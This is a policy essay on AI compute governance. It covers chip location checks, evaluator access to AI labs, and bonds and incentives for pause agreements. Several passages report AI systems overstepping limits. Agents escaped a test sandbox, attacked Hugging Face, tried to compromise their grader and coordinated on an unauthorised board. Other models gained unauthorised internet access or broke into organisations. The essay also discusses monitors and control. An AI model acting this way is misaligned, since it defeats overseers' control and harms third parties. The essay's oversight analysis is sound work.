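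Checks on location have advanced further. Engineers had demonstrated a method on H100 chips by 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia was showing customers an optional version at the end of that year. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use its tool, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool helps US officials check where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for providers that refuse.

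The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips and order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by Townhall, calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association represents companies that would bear the cost. Its warning is more plausible for remote locks than for location checks, which are already in use.

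In the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled customers' chips over an export violation. Negotiators who want to rely on licences would therefore have to start with a trial on a small cluster.

### What a remote stop costs

Nvidia's chief security officer argued in 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He was replying to China's internet regulator, which had summoned the company over suspected remote-shutdown features in its H20 chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. Nvidia denied that the chips had such features.

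An expiring licence is somewhat safer than a switch that responds to a shutdown command, because a hacker would have to block renewals until the current licences ran out, instead of stopping the chips with a single message. But a hacker who stole the signing keys could renew licences for a party that was breaking the agreement. A flaw in the lock would probably affect every chip of the same model.

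Accidental failures are expensive too. If a chip-hour rents for $2, stopping 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day. A training run can usually resume from its last saved copy, but a hospital using a model on those chips can't recover the lost day. Longer licences leave more time to repair a fault but also give a cheat more time to train. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would keep some services running.

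Buyers may also avoid chips that a foreign government can stop. A Townhall columnist recalls that after Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers began selling satellites with no American parts. Customers who distrust a licence could likewise turn to Huawei, which would reduce the share of the world's compute that the signers could stop.

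Their distrust has some basis. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. British customers lost access without warning. The order concerned models, not chips, but a cloud provider would have to obey a similar order about its datacentres, whatever it had promised its customers.

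### Proposals for international institutions

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The exporting states would keep custody of the chips and could still refuse to supply a certified country for other reasons, so weaker members would want a guarantee like the fuel bank's. The agreement would also put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

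A country under an import ban can keep using the chips it already has, but the ban works because those chips fall behind what frontier training requires. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, a country whose cluster can just train a leading model today would have a quarter of the necessary compute after a year and a sixteenth after two. But if a pacing agreement froze the size of training runs, the same cluster would remain large enough until it wore out. The more the agreement slowed the growth of training compute, the less a ban would threaten a violator. Belfield's later phases include features on the chips, and a pacing agreement would need those much earlier.

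*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a central authority hold the licences, which it could use as a "pause button" for chips already in operation. A single authority could act quickly, but whoever controlled it could favour its friends or sell renewals. Requiring several signatures would make that abuse harder, at the risk of deadlock.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simpler scheme, in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud providers confirm the notice before supplying the compute. The board considers this technically feasible now, but the scheme relies on the cloud providers, some of which train competing models. Developers could also rent from a provider in a country that had not joined the scheme.

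In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) focus on countries that control little or no AI compute. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Other countries risk losing access if they rely on American or Chinese systems, and falling behind if they don't. The paper therefore proposes that middle powers pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. The partnership could start with rented compute, but should minimise its use of compute that is owned by foreign companies or located in non-member states.

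Pooling would protect the members from a foreign landlord ending their lease. It would not make them independent of American chip designers, and it could recreate Eurodif among the members if most of the chips were in one country. Suppose instead that five members each own 100,000 chips and spread them equally over five sites, one in each country. A member that seized its own site would gain 80,000 chips from the others but lose the 80,000 it kept at their sites. This protection is weaker for the largest training runs, which work best with all the chips in one place. The members could take turns hosting these runs, but each host would have its best opportunity to seize the chips during its turn.

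## What keeps evaluators' access open when a company wants it closed?

Several parties can share custody of a datacentre, but a company that admits evaluators still controls almost everything they need. It owns the models, the offices and the records, employs the people who can explain them, and often pays the evaluators. If it dislikes what they find, it can cancel their logins the same day.

Until recently, evaluators had little protection, even in writing, against a company closing their access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's statement that it had tried informal pre-release testing with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies but had no formal arrangements or access commitments. Researchers without such contacts have to use ordinary customer accounts, which companies can also restrict, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out.

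### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that it had chosen the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

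A team of six from METR followed in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

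SecureBio has weaker rights at Anthropic than METR does and needs approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to please the company until then. The story mentions no end date or notice period for METR's access. If the contract has neither, Anthropic can end that access at any time.

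OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The table combines the tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with the limits reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.)

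| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Four months; OpenAI chooses the staff it may interview and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
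| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined |

According to an NPR report carried in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. Such an employee therefore could not report a problem to them without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

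Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. He thought it plausibly met the White House Accord but fell short of Altman's promise. The Accord is worded loosely enough that a programme could meet it and still fall short of that promise.

### What access has produced

The best-known outside investigation followed a failure at OpenAI in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. Holland & Knight recounts that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board.

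OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but the investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to study how the agents had worked together.

The three investigators had six days, enough time to read 8,640 messages, or about 12 per cent of the total, if each read one a minute for eight hours a day. They handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

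The attack was already public when the investigators arrived, and OpenAI had good reason to want a credible account of it. The case therefore shows what material investigators can see when they have access, but it is poor evidence that they would keep that access if a company opposed it.

METR conducted a longer investigation at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team's work. After 11 weeks, it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, although investors may have liked it.

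### Staying on good terms

METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on companies affects its work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR needs strong working relationships with them, and that this need influenced both the design of the assessment and smaller judgements. METR offered participants a "silent exit option" and contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each of these choices is defensible, but they all favour the companies. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

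Personal ties add to the pressure. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have met the people they assess.

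METR relies on donations and takes nothing from AI companies except free use of their products. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists them: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its rewards depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. METR appears to meet all three, yet by its own account it still holds back at times. Its restraint comes mostly from needing companies to grant it access again, which the letter's conditions on money and control do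 not address.

METR has nevertheless published at least one clearly unwelcome finding. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR also wrote a second version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it published both and recommended the original (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. A company that wants a reputation for safety can evidently tolerate criticism of its reasoning, but nobody knows whether it would tolerate a finding that stopped a product launch.

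### Fees paid in advance

Suppose evaluators are close to confirming a problem, and their report would cost the company $30 million in delays and lost sales. If the company can end their access before then at no cost, it saves $30 million.

The company could pay for five years of evaluation in advance, at $10 million a year, into an account run by a trustee. It could then no longer threaten to stop paying, and the evaluators could publish without worrying about next year's salaries. But the prepayment would not deter the company from closing access, because it could not recover the $50 million either way. To deter that, the company would also have to post a bond of more than $30 million, which it would forfeit by ending access early. The forfeited bond should go to a research fund, so that the evaluators have no reason to provoke the company into ending their access.

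Prepayment also doesn't protect an evaluator's other business with the developer. If a consulting firm earned $10 million a year from evaluating a developer and $40 million from selling the developer's products, the trustee would protect only the $10 million. And as the five years run out, evaluators who hope for a new contract have a reason to be lenient. Having the trustee choose the next evaluator would remove that reason. Anthropic itself thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times.

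### The right to publish after access ends

A company gains less by ending access if evaluators keep the right to publish what they have already seen. Suppose a report of a problem would cost the company $30 million, and there is a 70 per cent chance that evaluators have already seen enough to report it. Ending access then saves the company only $9 million on average, so a bond slightly above $9 million would deter it.

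The company's best response would be to close access sooner, before the evaluators understand the evidence, or to keep them from seeing it at all. METR's team also works on Anthropic's computers, so if it lost access it would probably lose its notes. METR could protect itself by placing an encrypted draft in escrow every two weeks, though Anthropic would want assurance that nobody could open a draft before Anthropic had checked it for secrets.

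Redaction is a bigger gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

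His reason is plausible, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR can object in public, but it can't show what it is objecting to. The two sides could appoint an arbitrator who may read the full text and rule on each disputed redaction. The main risk to an honest company would be that one more person would know its secrets.

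### Automatic public notice

A silent exit lets a company shut evaluators out without anyone drawing conclusions. An automatic notice removes that protection.

How much outsiders can learn from the notice depends on why companies usually end access. Suppose 10 per cent of companies have a serious hidden problem. Half of those end access early, and so do 5 per cent of the others, for ordinary reasons such as a reorganisation. Then 5 per cent of all companies end access early with a hidden problem, and 4.5 per cent do so without one. After a notice, outsiders should put the chance of a problem at about 53 per cent, up from 10. If customers and investors react in proportion, the rise of 43 percentage points costs the company about $13 million in the example. That is more than the $9 million it expects to save by closing access when publication rights survive, so the notice and those rights together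 could keep access open without a bond. This depends on people outside the field reading the notice, because otherwise it costs the company nothing.

Evaluators should not need the company's cooperation to reveal that they have lost access. They could publish a short weekly statement that they still have the access they were promised, and stop when it is no longer true. Internet companies have used a similar device, the "warrant canary", to hint that they have received a secret government order.

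A company can avoid triggering the notice by leaving the logins active while making the evaluators' access less useful. For example, it can wait a week before answering each question, or move knowledgeable staff to other projects. The weekly statement would therefore have to cover measurable terms, such as how many interview requests the company granted and how quickly it supplied documents.

### No release without a report

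A developer could also promise not to release a model until an outside evaluator has filed a report, whatever the report concludes. If each working day of delay costs the company $2 million, shutting the evaluators out for more than 15 working days would cost more than the $30 million it hoped to save. The promise would also discourage the hurried testing that SecureBio experienced, because a company that wanted to release on time would have to let the evaluators start earlier.

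If a company promises not to release a model until evaluators have reported on it, the evaluators could block the release by never finishing. A deadline of, say, 20 working days would prevent this, but only days with full access should count, so that the company can't use up the time by withholding access. The company could also break its promise when it became inconvenient, unless someone else controlled the release. Cloud providers could refuse to host a model without a report, though some of them develop competing models.

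The rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were all unreleased. To cover such models, a developer would also have to make internal use conditional on a report. That condition would slow the developer's own research and be much harder for outsiders to check.

### Rivals testing each other

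Developers could give one another access to their models, so that a company that shut out a rival's testers would also lose its own access to the rival's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*, a page on a little-known site, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models did well but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour when users tried to misuse them. The arrangement seems to have survived some hostility. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

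Reciprocity works if each company values what it learns from testing the other. Suppose testing a rival is worth $5 million a year to a company that discounts benefits by 10% for each year it has to wait. Closing access would cost it $45 million in later benefits, more than the $30 million it would save. But if both companies have something to hide, both may be glad to stop testing, or each may go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment. Competitors will also share far less with each other than Anthropic shares with METR, since a rival could use almost anything it learned.

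Evaluators could agree not to replace one that a company has expelled. This might work because there are only a few dozen such organisations in the world, at least until a large consulting firm took the job. It would also carry some legal risk in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 against court-appointed lawyers who had together refused new cases until their fees went up. A boycott over access instead of fees would be easier to defend, but few small nonprofits would want to test that in court.

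### When the evaluator is the one who cheats

Companies have reason to limit access, because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry a training method from one to another, or leave to join a competitor. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly for this reason, but may share it when an assessment depends on it.

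METR tries to keep its access mainly by limiting who knows companies' confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Clubic reports that METR's team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. These restrictions reduce leaks but make it harder for METR to notice that two companies have the same problem.

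A deposit that researchers forfeit if they leak secrets would have to be very large. If a rival offers a researcher $5 million for a secret and leakers are caught half the time, the deposit would need to be more than $10 million. Evaluators could more realistically accept a ban on working for any AI developer for two years after an assessment, with part of their pay held back until the ban ends. An organisation that depends on evaluation work also has a strong reason to keep secrets, because it stands to lose access to every developer at once. The same risk makes METR careful not to offend developers.

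Courts help the company much more than the evaluators. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison, whereas evaluators who lose their access may have no legal claim. A company that wanted to remove the evaluators could also accuse them of a leak. The agreement should therefore let the company suspend only the person it accuses, not the whole team, while a neutral panel investigates.

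### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't send its supervisors away. American examiners can question a national bank's officers under oath, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Banks pay for their own supervision, but they don't choose the examiners or negotiate the fee.

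The number of evaluators also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow processes established over decades. He thinks METR's six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

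Secure access has not always led to action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Bank examiners' findings are generally confidential, so depositors could not act on them either. METR can't order Anthropic to change anything, but it can tell the public what it found.

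California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. Embedded evaluators would have comparable protection only if a legislature required companies to give them access, as Amodei's proposed law would.

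## What keeps rivals to an agreed pause or release date?

Outside evaluators working inside a company may be the only outsiders who could tell that it had broken an agreement to slow down, because most of the work on a new model happens before the public sees it. A developer can promise to delay a model's public release, delay its internal use, or limit the development of new models. Rivals can easily check whether a model has been released, but they can see very little of internal use or development.

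### What rivals can see

Anyone can find out whether a model is on sale, so an agreed release date can be checked without inspectors, and false alarms are unlikely. But a developer that keeps to the date can still use the model internally before then, including to build the next one. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But keeping a model from customers doesn't stop a company's research, as METR's findings about Anthropic's unreleased models show.

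Delaying releases can even widen the leading developer's lead. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to learn from. A release delay would do the same, while the leader kept improving its own models.

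Anthropic's 14-day wait is a promise about internal use. It exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. The FRONTIER Act has been before the US Congress since July 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the bill would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Rivals would not see these summaries.

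Limits on development are just as hard to see. When Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, no outsider had seen the original date. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore believes that Anthropic moved something, but nobody outside the company can confirm the dates.

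*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each promise would slow a developer. A 60-to-90-day wait before internal use would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland advocates much longer waits, and in August had suggested with colleagues that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

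### What a head start is worth

Suppose the first developer to reach some milestone wins a prize worth 100, and the others get nothing. If N evenly matched developers all keep to a pause, each has a 1/N chance of winning. If one of them secretly carries on and is then certain to win, it gains

100 − 100/N.

To deter cheating, a bond has to exceed 50 with two developers and 80 with five. An honest developer can expect 50 from the race when there are two developers, but only 20 when there are five. A larger group is also more likely to include a cheat. If each member has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, two will both do so 90 per cent of the time, but five will all do so only 77 per cent of the time.

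A developer also gains more from breaking a pause when the race is close. In a hypothetical race between two developers, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if they are level, and each month of lead adds about 8 percentage points, so a six-month lead makes winning certain. A developer that starts level and breaks a three-month pause raises its chance from 50 to 75 per cent. A leader already five months ahead would raise its chance only from 92 to 100 per cent, and a developer eight months behind would go from no chance to 8 per cent.

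American developers are close enough to each other to be in the range where they have the most to gain from cheating. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But cheating gains them less if second place is also valuable, as it may be. If first place is worth 100 and second place 60, two evenly matched developers can each expect 80 by keeping to the pause, and a certain win adds only 20. Ordinary competition for customers is probably closer to this case than a race to superintelligence would be.

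### A commitment that Anthropic withdrew

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

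The argument fits the figures above, since a developer loses most by pausing when its rivals are close. But the commitment was supposed to hold in exactly those conditions. Anthropic could withdraw it because it was the company's own policy, and Anthropic had put up no deposit and needed no one else's consent. The withdrawal did not breach an agreement, since Anthropic made it openly and its rivals had promised nothing in return.

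In November, Amodei made another promise of this kind, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. But thezvi found no explanation of how the company would discover this. Without a stated test for this, nobody could show that Anthropic was obliged to stop.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. By the end of August, the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

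On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

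These decisions show that companies will sometimes stop even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI described the September pause as "a real competitive cost" in *People must remain in control of the future*, and added that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. But each company was responding to a failure of its own systems, and carrying on might have led to lawsuits or further attacks. An agreed pause has to hold even a company that has had no such failure. Each company also chose for itself when to restart.

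OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about a week after announcing the pause, but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused to match it could have waited three weeks without knowing OpenAI had restarted. Before resuming, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes for other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year.

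The September statements had set no dates or limits, so developers broke no promise by continuing to release products. Anthropic released one model on 28 September and another on 7 October, the day OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of a new ChatGPT interface, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Subscribers had meanwhile sued four developers, claiming that the statements formed an illegal agreement, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

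Anthropic's pretraining delay in November is better evidence of restraint, since the company said no incident had prompted it. But we can learn little from it about whether rivals would keep an agreement, because none of them had agreed to wait too.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Several designs would replace separate decisions with a common rule. The pledges suggested for them here are illustrations, not part of the published proposals.

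*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an early proposal, proposed that every developer stop related research when one developer's model fails a test, so that reporting a failure would not leave a developer behind its rivals.

Each developer could deposit cash with an escrow agent and forfeit it for hiding a failed test or for continuing its research after learning of one. It should not lose money just for failing a test, because that would give it a reason to test less. The agent would return the deposit if a developer left the scheme after a notice period and had no open finding against it. After a pause, outside evaluators would confirm the safeguards and let everyone resume on the same day. The parties would also need to decide what happens if the evaluators can't agree. An automatic end date would prevent an endless pause, but might let developers resume while the danger remained.

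Under this design, the risk of an unnecessary pause rises with the number of developers, because one developer's failed test stops all the others. If five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful failure in a year, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is 23 per cent. The tests are also imprecise. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a result. A model that answers questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. They cite a suggestion to test that directly with a randomised trial of non-experts. Such a trial would be more convincing, but developers might race ahead while waiting for the results.

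### A treaty with the power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits only for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The audits would cover the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Earlier proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any figure would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train the same model with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model that had required 4 × 10²⁵ two years earlier.

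Cash is weak security when a government pledges it, so a government could instead pledge chips by placing them under jointly signed licences. If it let a run continue after an order to pause, the other signers would refuse to renew its licences. The government would regain full control of the chips when the treaty ended or after an agreed withdrawal period. Before a paused run could restart, the institutes would repeat the audit that had led to the pause. A developer's own national institute might be too lenient, and a rival's might never approve a restart, so at least one institute from a neutral country should have a vote.

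### Checkpoints based on capability

OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that the industry define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported that Altman backed the idea.

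Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity, the logarithm of this measure, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit to a first limit they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, their errors per token are 0.77 and 0.67, so only the second crosses a limit of 0.7. Measuring the error per character would fix this, provided both laboratories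 used the same text and neither had trained on it.

Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z, which would presumably make it bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. Pachocki acknowledged that the limit would miss advances made after pretraining.

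OpenAI has already published its own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI's disclosure could be the first small step in a staged exchange if other laboratories published their figures too. Each laboratory could then pledge a bond or its executives' shares. It would lose the pledge if it trained past the limit before outside evaluators certified the milestone, and would get the pledge back once they had.

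The rule for ending a pause would affect who does the safety work. If all laboratories may resume once any one of them publishes an adequate monitoring method, a laboratory that develops one has a reason to share it, but the others can wait for it to pay for the research. If each laboratory has to prove that its own safeguards are adequate, one that invests in safety can resume first, but it may then prefer to keep its methods secret.

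### Moving compute to customers

Developers could slow their research without leaving chips idle. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of a company's compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent as capabilities work shrinks. The company can sell more, so keeping the agreement costs it less and a smaller pledge is enough to secure its compliance. The benefit depends on demand, since prices would fall if every developer offered much more capacity at once.

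Lifland and colleagues suggest a version that requires companies to use, for example, 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. To avoid disputes over what counts as safety research, auditors would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 per cent. A company would then have little reason to use that share to develop a valuable new training method, because its competitors could read about it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would shift resources only after automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

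A company could post a bond and lose part of it in proportion to how far an audit of its compute showed it had exceeded the cap on capabilities work. An escrow agent could return part of the bond after each quarter in which the company complied. Restarting would be simple, because the parties could raise the cap from, say, 20 per cent to 30 and then 40, with a few months of monitoring at each level.

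A company could easily cheat by restarting capabilities work in secret. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and moves 46 per cent of them back to that work the day after a fortnightly report. By the next report, it will have used them for about 15 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of very roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company's bond would have to cover the value of that run, or auditors would have to check more often.

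### Who gains from going slower

Pacing can help careful developers. In the earlier example, a developer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 25 per cent if it alone spends three months on safety work, but stays at 50 per cent if its rival has to do the same. OpenAI uses this argument for shared standards. Fist and colleagues also say that good policy must not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories.

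Which companies gain depends on how the pause is designed. A cap on the share of compute used for research keeps companies in their current order, because a company with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much research. A capability limit lets followers catch up while the leader waits. The leader therefore gives up more, and the race becomes closest just before the restart, when cheating brings the greatest advantage. The parties could reduce both problems by letting the leader restart earlier than the others, by the number of months it led before the pause.

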